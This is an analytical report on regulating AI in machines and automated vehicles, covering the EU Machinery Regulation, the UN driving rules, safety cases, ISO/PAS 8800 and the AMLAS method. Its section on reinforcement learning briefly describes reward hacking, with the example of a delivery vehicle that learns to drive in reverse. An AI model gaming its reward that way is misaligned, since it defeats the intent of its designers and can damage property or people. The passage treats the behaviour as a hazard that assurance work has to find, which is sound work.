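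### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The term "self-evolving" also determines who checks the machine. Part A of Annex I includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. An outside body must always assess them. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. The maker can assess these itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

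Most models in machines are frozen, meaning that the developer fixes their parameters before sale and they do not learn in use. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and its recitals leave it unclear whether the term covers frozen models. In recital 54, European Union lawmakers explain that self-evolving systems need outside assessment because of features such as their dependence on data and their opacity. A frozen model also depends on its training data and is just as opaque. But recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model may fit only part of this description, because it can no longer learn but nobody programmed its recognition rules.

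Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the wider reading. It accepts that few AI applications learn during operation, but holds that a system trained before sale still counts if it is designed to be able to adapt its behaviour based on that learning. Intertek could gain business from this reading, but the reading has some support because Annex III forbids changes during a machine's learning phase that could create a hazard. If only models that keep learning counted, Part A would cover very few safety systems.

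The narrower reading fits the wording better. "Self-evolving" describes a system that changes by itself, and the rules on risk assessment refer to behaviour that evolves over the machine's life. A model that engineers retrain in their office and send out as an update has not changed itself. TÜV AI.Lab, which had strong reasons to prefer a wide reading, also took the Regulation's AI rules to cover machines whose behaviour keeps developing.

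Official guidance had not settled the matter by spring 2026. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions among the experts drafting the guide to the Regulation. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission's expert group approved some draft chapters on 5 November and that the Commission released them as a temporary and partial publication. The guide will not bind the courts, even once it is finished.

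For a camera system that detects people near a robot arm, the narrower reading would lead to these results:

| Person detector | Category in Annex I | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning, sold separately | Part A | Always |
| Keeps learning, built in by the arm's maker | Part A | Always, for that system only |
| Frozen, sold separately | Part B | Unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
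| Frozen, built in by the arm's maker | Apparently none | No |

The dispute matters less than it seems for a frozen detector sold separately, because its maker will need an outside body even in Part B until suitable standards exist. The European Commission told its expert group that it would restrict existing standards where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

The last row is more troubling. Part A expressly includes self-evolving systems built into a machine, but Part B has no matching entry for built-in person detectors, and ordinary robot arms are not in Annex I. If the arm does not require an outside check, the detector fails the third step of the test in Article 6(1) and is not high-risk. The delegated acts would then not apply to it, although they could cover the same detector bought from a supplier. The unions' forklift might be excluded in the same way if its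 braking model is frozen and built in. A court might avoid this result by reading "self-evolving" more widely. The problem predates the move to Section B, since Article 6(1) applied the same test when machinery was in Section A.

### Is there a two-year gap?

The two-year limbo that Ståhl and Romani complain of would have lasted just as long under the AI Act. Safety law still covers machines in the meantime, through the existing directive until January 2027 and the Machinery Regulation after that. Until harmonised standards are available, Ahmadi and Haas advise makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science, partly to limit liability.

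The real difference is that if the Commission is late, the AI duties for lifts, which are still in Section A, begin on 2 August 2028 anyway, while no new duties for robots begin until it acts. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by two more. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the text by about the start of April 2028. In August 2026, Ståhl and Romani reported that the Commission had started the work but that nobody yet knew precisely how each requirement would carry over.

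Delay is a realistic risk. European Parliament Research notes that the European standards bodies missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the AI Act's standards. The guide to the Machinery Regulation was still incomplete less than three months before the Regulation was due to apply.

A weak delegated act could do more lasting harm than a late one. Parliament and the Council can reject the Commission's text but cannot amend it. If they found the rules on training data inadequate near the deadline, they would have to accept them or leave machines with no new AI rules for longer. The Commission will also have to decide how to treat existing designs. The AI Act lets a company keep selling an unchanged type of system that was on the market before the duties began, and a similar exemption for machinery could keep older person detectors on sale for years after 2028.

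## The case for judging the whole vehicle or machine

Supporters of both legal views assume that someone must write requirements for the AI, either in a general law or in a law for one kind of product. A third view is that safety rules need not mention AI. The rules would instead require the whole car or machine to be safe, and the maker would decide how to build it and what to prove about each part.

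### Why leave the AI out?

The simplest argument is that a classifier's error can hurt someone only through what the vehicle does. Most of the perception errors that Kaul and colleagues examined would not have led to a critical event, so a rule that counted errors would mostly count ones that were not dangerous.

A score for one part also misses mistakes in how the maker fits the part into the machine. Suppose a stop-sign detector is almost perfect, but its labels reach the decision unit half a second late because the car's computer is busy. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 6.7 metres in that time. Testing the car on a track could reveal the delay, but testing the detector on stored images would not. A machine can also be safe when one part scores poorly. In a robot cell with a light barrier, a mediocre person detector does little harm, and forcing the maker to improve it might not make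 anyone safer.

Techniques also change faster than regulations. A UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists hand-written rules, deep learning, generative AI and reinforcement learning among the main approaches to AI. A requirement that a car stop at stop signs would apply whichever approach it used, but a minimum accuracy for drawing boxes around stop signs would be meaningless for a car in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking.

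At the UN working party on automated vehicles, a Russian expert proposed that regulators treat AI as software, and therefore as a design feature, and write no design requirements for it. He also said that the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. If he was right about that, regulators who check only the whole car need good reason to believe that those checks would expose the AI's weaknesses.

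Such checks are easier for a robot arm in a fixed cell. An inspector can move a dummy towards the arm at walking speed from every side, repeat the test with the dummy crouching, and see whether the arm stops in time. Nobody can test a car at every junction in every kind of weather, so regulators of automated driving have come to rely less on fixed tests and more on safety cases.

### The two UN instruments of June 2026

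The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two instruments on automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes them as sharing one technical foundation. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain. These include "Level 3" systems, which may ask a person to take over, and "Level 4" systems, which need no such person within that domain. Neither instrument covers driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

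Much of the published analysis covers the January 2026 draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* lists the later changes, which were mostly editorial but also affected data recording and what the car does when it cannot continue driving.

#### The safety level

The draft Global Technical Regulation requires the system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and requires the maker to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft contains qualitative requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no objective and quantitative performance requirements.

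The UK government's consultation on its safety standard, *Automated Vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), points out that a competent and careful driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, objects that the draft does not define the human baseline or explain how a maker would demonstrate equivalence.

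Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves much of this to the maker, who can compare the car with a model of a reference driver, check it against the behaviour expected of good drivers, or combine the two. For example, one maker might calculate when an attentive person would notice a half-hidden stop sign, while another might check that the car slows down wherever parked vehicles block its view of the roadside. The guidance does not favour either method, so authorities may have to compare cars that were measured against different standards.

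#### The safety management system

A safety management system is a company's set of processes and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks. The draft requires one that covers suppliers and runs from development to use on the road, with periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The audits can reveal weaknesses that a test drive would miss, such as a team that retrains a model without telling the people who maintain the hazard analysis. But the Alliance says the draft does not clearly state what qualifications auditors need or how often they must visit.

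#### Simulation, track and road tests

Makers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a dangerous scene, but the results are useful only if the simulated car behaves much like the real one. For the stop-sign car, the maker could place a half-hidden sign on a track, reproduce the scene in the simulator and compare the distances at which the real and simulated cars detect the sign. If the simulated car detects it 20 metres earlier than the real one, the simulator overstates the safety margin.

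Authorities assess whether such simulation tools are credible. The draft also sets requirements for the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation, which the Alliance considers far too prescriptive. Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. The European Commission proposed guidance, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that would allow these tests within the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it.

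The draft sets no minimum number of scenarios, and the Alliance fears an "infinite test space". The Commission proposes judging coverage by the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules together, because none of these is enough alone. A fixed number would be easier to meet, but makers could reach it with easy scenarios.

#### Monitoring and reporting in service

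After sale, the maker must monitor the system, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. In the January draft, the events that had to be reported included injuries that needed medical attention and damage that required towing. The Alliance complains that the injury rule could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that the towing rule could cover a car with one broken sensor. Neither rule would apply to a car that ran a stop sign on an empty road, so the maker's own monitoring would have to find that error before someone was hurt.

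### What the instruments require of AI

Sidley's analysis describes no separate requirement for AI, such as a minimum model accuracy or a standard for training data, and states that the draft mandates no specific technology. The outline of the draft in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, has no heading for AI either. The draft did mention AI, however. In December 2025, two associations of vehicle makers and suppliers proposed clarifying its statement on AI, as the title of CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) indicates.

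The rules still affect the trained model indirectly. The maker must identify hazards, such as the stop-sign car's model missing a sign, and show how it controls them. According to the working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated automotive safety systems do not keep learning on the road. Retraining the model creates a new version of the system, which the maker must validate again and release under the UN rules on software updates. On that view, much of the dispute over "self-evolving" behaviour in machinery law does not apply to cars, because any retraining leads to a fresh check.

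### Legal force and national rules

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote.

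Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the US and China. It is a template and places no direct duty on carmakers. Each party is expected to begin a national process for adopting all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

The European Union requires approval before sale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the new UN Regulation to its approval rules soon after adoption.

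In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second step to type approval. The government must authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally, and a regulator then monitors it in use. In June 2026, the Department for Transport was still consulting on the safety principles for authorisation and had not yet consulted on the details of the process. It proposed holding vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, partly to match the UN rules.

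In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. In May 2026, no federal safety standard for automated driving was in force, although federal crash-reporting rules applied. The US Department of Transportation has since sought to simplify those rules and renew them for three years. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law.

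China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types. The standard excludes automatic parking, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The version that IGARR's *China* (2026) described in March combined an assessment of the safety case with tests of the vehicle. A Chinese delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the global draft but are more detailed. For example, if the person in a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside.

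### A safety case for the stop-sign car

A safety case has a top claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each of them. It also needs an argument for why the smaller claims are sufficient.

Suppose a car drives itself through suburbs at up to 30 miles per hour, on dry and wet roads. The maker's top claim is that the car creates no unreasonable risk of injury at junctions with stop signs. It might support that claim as follows:

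| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car learns of each stop sign in time to stop | Recorded approaches to real signs; a map of known signs |
| Once it knows of a sign, it stops at the line | Track tests on dry and wet asphalt; an analysis of brake and computer faults under ISO 26262 |
| If it misses a sign, it still brakes for crossing traffic | Track tests with dummy vehicles; simulation |
| The maker finds and corrects problems that appear in use | Trial records of how quickly staff noticed missed signs |

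The first two sub-claims are meant to show that the car will stop, the third that harm is limited if the first fails, and the fourth that changes in the roads and the car are dealt with. A reviewer should look for gaps. None of the four covers a car that brakes for a nonexistent sign and is hit from behind, so the maker needs a fifth sub-claim.

The first sub-claim depends most on the AI. According to the stopping-distance formula, the car must detect a sign from at least 50.72 metres away to stop from 30 miles per hour on wet asphalt. If it detected the sign in time in all 3,000 recorded approaches, and those approaches are a fair sample of the junctions the car will meet, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than one approach in 1,000 will end in a late detection. This follows from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* when there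 are no failures in *n* trials.

Suppose workers put up a temporary stop sign at some roadworks and park a van partly in front of it. The sign is not on the map. In a similar simulation by Vassilev and colleagues, with an ambulance instead of a van, the models' average confidence did not reach the threshold until 13.55 metres from the sign. If the 3,000 approaches included no roadworks, they are very weak evidence about this situation. This doubt defeats the first sub-claim, even though every recorded result is correct.

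The maker could have the car slow to 10 miles per hour near roadworks. The car would then need only about 8.6 metres to stop, by the same formula with a reaction time of one second and a wet-road friction of 0.25. The maker could also exclude roadworks from the operational design domain. Both solutions require the car to recognise roadworks reliably, so the maker has to add a claim about the AI.

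### UL 4600, the earlier model

In 2020, the US standards organisation UL published an earlier model for this approach, UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires the maker to provide a safety case covering the whole product, but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark for driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the maker must consider. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements during use to check whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

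Although UL 4600 is a standard for judging the whole vehicle, it has a section on machine learning that requires the maker to address matters such as the quality of training data. The maker therefore cannot decide for itself whether the trained model needs special attention.

### Looking for evidence that the car is safe

The party seeking approval writes the safety case and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites this bias, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

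In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the safety case had missed the key dangers.

The draft UN rules address this with an independent review and an assessment by the authority. The Alliance notes that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and wants makers to be able to use a separate internal team. An internal reviewer may know the system better but is less free to delay a launch.

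Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for doubts part of the safety case. Anyone who finds a reason a claim might be false records it as a "defeater". The team must then refute it, change the system or the claim, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt too small to matter. The record of the roadworks sign would stay in the file for the authority to read. The team must also state why each step in the argument is valid, such as why the sub-claims in the table cover every way of failing at a stop sign.

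The method also asks how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, with *E* for the evidence and *C* for the claim, is:

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure ranges from −1 (strong evidence against the claim) to 1 (strong evidence for it). Suppose the claim is that the car detects half-hidden signs in time. A car that does so might pass a test with fully visible signs 99% of the time, but a car that does not might still pass 95% of the time. The measure is then about 0.02, so a pass gives almost no support for the claim. If the pass rates in a test with half-hidden signs are 90% and 10%, the measure is 0.8.

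This approach works well against a maker that piles up easy tests, but it helps less with doubts that nobody has thought of. The probabilities are also often judgements by people who want the car approved. Outside reviewers therefore still matter, particularly if they can add defeaters of their own.

### Can authorities judge the argument?

The Alliance says no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. Its members have an interest in avoiding a requirement for approval before launch, but the problem is real. An assessor has to understand simulation, statistics, braking and machine learning well enough to notice what is missing from a large file.

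Mutual recognition could make a weak assessor's mistakes more harmful, because an approval by one country counts in the others. At the January session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also applied to countries that accept approvals granted elsewhere. The UK representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. This lets smaller countries avoid building a full team of specialists, but they have to trust the granting authority's judgement.

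The Alliance would prefer the US regulator to audit documents and concentrate on monitoring after launch. That would need fewer specialists at the start, but a bad argument might then go unnoticed until there is a crash. Confirmatory tests are a better remedy, though a partial one. An authority that doubts a claim about half-hidden signs can put such a sign on a test track, but it still has to know which claim to doubt. The planned amendments to the UN rules are another chance to improve assessment, with final drafts due by January 2029 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

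### Claims about the whole rest on claims about the AI

In the stop-sign example, the argument that the whole car is safe soon depends on whether a trained model can recognise signs and roadworks. Critics conclude that the AI component needs its own safety requirements. Supporters of whole-vehicle rules can agree that makers need such requirements internally but deny that the law should set them, because a car with a reliable map may need less from its camera model than a car without one.

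This is a sound reason not to fix one accuracy figure for every car, but the authority still has to judge the evidence about the model. It could avoid that task only by demanding enough driving to show directly that the whole car is safe. By the rule of three, the car would have to complete about 30 million approaches without a late detection to show with 95% confidence that late detections happen in fewer than one approach in ten million. If the maker then retrained the model, some or all of that driving might no longer count as evidence.

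## The case for separate safety requirements on the AI component

Supporters of separate requirements for the trained model derive those requirements from each machine's hazards, so they do not need to set the same accuracy figure for every product.

The robot arm needs half a second to stop, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second takes 1.25 seconds to reach it from the edge of a two-metre zone. The camera model therefore has 0.75 seconds to detect them, or about seven frames at ten frames per second. If the zone begins one metre from the arm, the model has 0.125 seconds, or about one frame. A developer who knows only that the model should detect people reliably cannot tell which limit to train for.

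### Why test the part as well as the machine?

Developers often let the training data serve as the specification. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) argue that this approach, though appealing, works badly for rare events such as accidents. Ordinary images contain few of the scenes that lead to an accident, so developers need a written requirement that specifies which scenes to collect and test.

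Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, complains that people "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". In the mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann suggests asking AI developers how they manage requirements and versions, and requesting solid proof that their concept is valid.

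Tests of the whole machine also take a long time to cover rare scenes. Suppose one junction approach in 1,000 combines thick fog with a half-hidden stop sign. A maker that recorded 3,000 approaches, as in the earlier safety case, would have about three examples. If the car missed the sign in half of such scenes, it would still have a one-in-eight chance of missing none of the three. A developer can run the model alone on hundreds of images of foggy, half-hidden signs in minutes. That test would not reveal a delay elsewhere in the car's computer, so supporters want both kinds of test.

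### ISO/PAS 8800 step by step

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a less formal document than a full standard. It covers safety-related electronics that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It does not prescribe in detail what makes an AI component safe enough because, ISO explains, AI applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Instead, the maker builds a safety argument for each project.

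The process has six main steps, which Hawkins sets out in his stop-sign example:

1. The vehicle team analyses the hazards under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and passes safety requirements to the AI team.
2. The AI team defines the component's inputs, including the scenes it must handle and the format of the images. It then refines the requirements. Each new one must trace back to something the vehicle team supplied, to an assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.
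3. The AI team justifies its choice of technology and adds measures against the errors that remain.
4. It writes requirements for the data, links them to the safety requirements, and analyses how gaps in the data could lead to a violation.
5. Testers verify the component against pass/fail criteria. They then validate that it meets the vehicle team's original requirements once it is in the vehicle.
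6. If the component falls short, or meets its requirements for only some inputs, the AI team reports this to the vehicle team.

The specification also covers the period after launch, when the maker collects data from the road, re-evaluates the argument, and validates and approves models again after retraining.

The sixth step links the safety of the component to the safety of the whole vehicle. A vehicle team that learns of a weakness can lower the car's speed, add a sensor or narrow the operational design domain. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to a model that estimates a battery's charge and describes the same exchange between the AI component and the safety concept of the machine around it. It also shows that pre-processing software without AI falls outside the specification and stays under ISO 26262, even when it is part of the AI component.

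The specification also covers AI that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance and does not need to understand the car's surroundings. Both documents apply to other uses. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) starts from system requirements written under ISO 21448 and derives requirements for a module that detects whether an automated car is inside its operational design domain.

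One objection is that the process starts too late. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken the vehicle's safety target down into error rates for the AI component, and that they have not done this for Level 3 cars. Hawkins's example has a similar gap, because he lists the factors behind the 95% figure but not the calculation.

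### Planned standards

ISO is preparing a series of full standards on AI safety in road vehicles. In March it abandoned an earlier proposal, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), and on 7 October it registered two new projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. Registration is an early stage, so carmakers will probably rely on the 2024 specification for some time.

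ISO began two supporting projects in June 2026. One is *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (ISO, 2026), and the other will apply the 2024 specification to automotive use cases (ISO, 2026).

For robots and other machines, there is more general guidance in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It covers three uses of AI:

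- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera model that stops a robot arm
- AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function, such as a light barrier, protects people
- AI that helps engineers to design safety functions.

The report describes methods and risks. Its successor, TS 22440, will add requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a project notice from the German standards body DIN. In April, the comment period closed on a draft of the worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026).

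### The York method

The stop-sign example also follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins and five colleagues at the University of York published this method in 2021, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification, and deployment in the machine. At each stage, the team adds a section to a safety case for the component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-detection model in an emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

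AMLAS always requires the team to set limits for both performance and robustness. Performance is how well the model scores on a chosen measure. Robustness is how well it handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, such as images taken in rain. If another part of the machine can catch the model's mistakes, the vehicle team can set less demanding requirements for it.

The people who verify the model look for realistic ways to make it fail, and they hide their test data from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who saw an image the model failed on could train the model to handle that image without fixing the general weakness.

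An AMLAS safety case assumes that the vehicle team passed down the right requirements. If 80 metres is too short for a particular car, the component could pass every test and the car could still fail to stop in time.

### The stop-sign example

Besides the requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, Hawkins's vehicle analysis produces two more for the component:

- It must report a nonexistent stop sign in less than 1% of frames.
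- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins's wording of the 1% limit is hard to follow, but *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) states it clearly, using the same example.

The AI team then translates all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Accepting less confident detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean is normally taken over several kinds of object. A detection counts as correct if the model's box overlaps the true box well enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

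The model must keep this score under all of the following conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Surrounding light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The team also derives requirements for the data. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, taken on roads in Germany, although the car will drive in the UK. The team keeps 20% of each class for internal testing.

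| Data requirement | How the team in the example meets it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Uses a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removes signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Trains the people who draw the boxes and checks random samples |
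| The data contain equal numbers of every UK sign | Combines rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer speed-limit signs |
| Images cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | Adds artificial rain, fog and glare |

To save time, the developers start with a network from a self-driving truck and train it further. They produce many candidate models and pick the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. People other than the developers create the verification images, which include hard combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

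Hawkins considers fog a particular challenge for this car's camera and wants the model to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. The chosen model's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

### Does a score of 0.90 meet the three requirements?

An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the model detects signs in 95% of frames. Suppose a model finds 90% of the signs in the test images with no false alarms, but never finds the other 10%. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as 0 after that, so its average precision is 0.90. The model passes, even though it misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows.

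The score can also hide false alarms. If nearly all the test images contain a stop sign, the test barely measures how often the model would report a stop sign on stretches of road without one, where a car does most of its driving.

The overlap between the detected box and the true box is a poor measure of distance error. Suppose the car estimates how far away a sign is from its size in the image. If the detected box is 10% too wide and 10% too tall, a sign 80 metres away would seem about seven metres closer, which is almost six times the permitted error. The boxes would still overlap by 83%, and developers often count 50% as enough.

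Hawkins accepts that the team must justify the 0.90 threshold. For position, he proposes calculating distances from video images to show that a box with too poor an overlap to count as correct in the score would also break the 1.2-metre limit. This would show only that the score is no stricter than it needs to be. The team must instead show that any box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also counts as an error in the score.

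In York's guidance, Paterson and colleagues write that one value is rarely enough to define a safe level of performance, but they use only one in their stop-sign example. Separate limits for missed signs, false alarms and position would follow the safety requirements more directly. The team could still use average precision to compare candidate models.

The 95% requirement can also be read in two ways. If it applies to each sign separately, it is strict, because a car travelling at a steady speed would miss a sign for at most four of the 80 metres, even if all the missed frames came in a row. If it applies to all frames together, the model could miss one sign in 20 entirely and still pass.

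With a camera that takes 30 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm limit would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds. The decision unit can ignore a sign that appears in only one frame, but the model might mistake a red advertising board for a stop sign in every frame until the car has passed it. The team therefore needs to know whether errors occur separately or in clusters, and none of the three requirements covers this.

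### German roads, missing snow and artificial fog

German images are less of a problem for stop signs than for many other signs, because Germany and the UK both use a red octagon with the word "STOP". But removing German signs still leaves British ones missing, and UK regulations define far more than 43 kinds of sign. German drivers also usually see signs on the right side of the road, while British drivers see them on the left, so a model might learn to expect signs in the wrong part of the image. Hawkins notes that the images should also match the camera's position on the car, but the check he describes covers only the camera's performance and resolution.

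The table of conditions contains 1,728 combinations. The German collection has 52,000 images in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class on average, so it cannot contain a stop sign in every combination. Some combinations may not be viable, and the team can create artificial images for others. But these images are evidence of how the model handles real weather only if artificial fog affects it in much the same way as real fog. A model trained and tested on similar artificial fog may do well in both training and testing without being ready for real roads.

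A longer list of conditions makes full coverage harder. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that a sign detector that must handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to cover. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems and expect the development team to explain why the gaps do not matter.

That older example includes light and heavy snow and signs that are up to 70% hidden. The newer list leaves out snow and only covers signs up to 50% hidden. Hawkins describes the newer list as simplified, so the omission is not a mistake in a real car's requirements, but it shows how easily a condition can disappear between two lists written by largely the same people. If a list leaves out snow, a model can meet every requirement on it without anyone having tested the model in snow.

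The haze result is difficult to use because 0.5 is a setting in the image software, not a visibility distance. The car must cope with "high" fog, but the example does not link that level to the haze scale or report how well human drivers did on the same images. Hawkins and colleagues also argue that robustness test results in general mean little until someone translates them into real-world terms. A useful result would state, for example, that the model meets its requirement when visibility is at least 100 metres.

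### What the method can do about these gaps

Supporters can reply that the process exists to find such gaps. Hawkins presents a single pass through it and expects a real project to repeat every stage. A team that found snow missing would add it to the list, collect images, retrain the model and test it again. A reviewer can also see and challenge each assumption, as with the single score above. That would be much harder if the developer supplied only a model and its test results.

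Some weaknesses will remain after retraining, and the AI team must report them to the vehicle team. The vehicle team could then allow the car to operate only up to a certain level of fog, as Hawkins suggests. The car would have to recognise reliably when the fog exceeds that level, as with the roadworks in the earlier safety case.

This reply is strong for fog, which the team knew about and tested, but much weaker for a condition that nobody listed, because the team would have no test result to report. The maker would have to rely on monitoring the cars in use, or on a vehicle that stays safe even when the model fails for an unknown reason.

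### Models that learn by trial and error

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and it suits large language models less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for language models in vehicles. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

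A model trained this way has no fixed set of labelled images, so the team writes plans for training, internal tests and verification instead. The simulator it trains in must be accurate and cover the conditions the machine will work in. The team must also look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load.

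If the model controls the whole vehicle, the requirements for the model and the vehicle are largely the same. A single steering movement is hard to label as right or wrong, so the team has to judge whole journeys. Testing the model therefore differs little in practice from testing the vehicle.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements in the developers' tests and in the verification team's 500 trials with random starting positions. The team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle.

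| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of trials | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of trials | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle. The evidence for the first failure is weak. With 250 trials, chance could easily move the success rate by six percentage points, so the true rate might be above 60%. The finding that the vehicle passes the first requirement from random starts is just as uncertain. The second failure is clear, because an average above 20 steps means that some journeys broke the limit. But an average of 15.5 does not show that every journey from a random start stayed within the limit, so the team should have counted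 the journeys that went over 20 steps.

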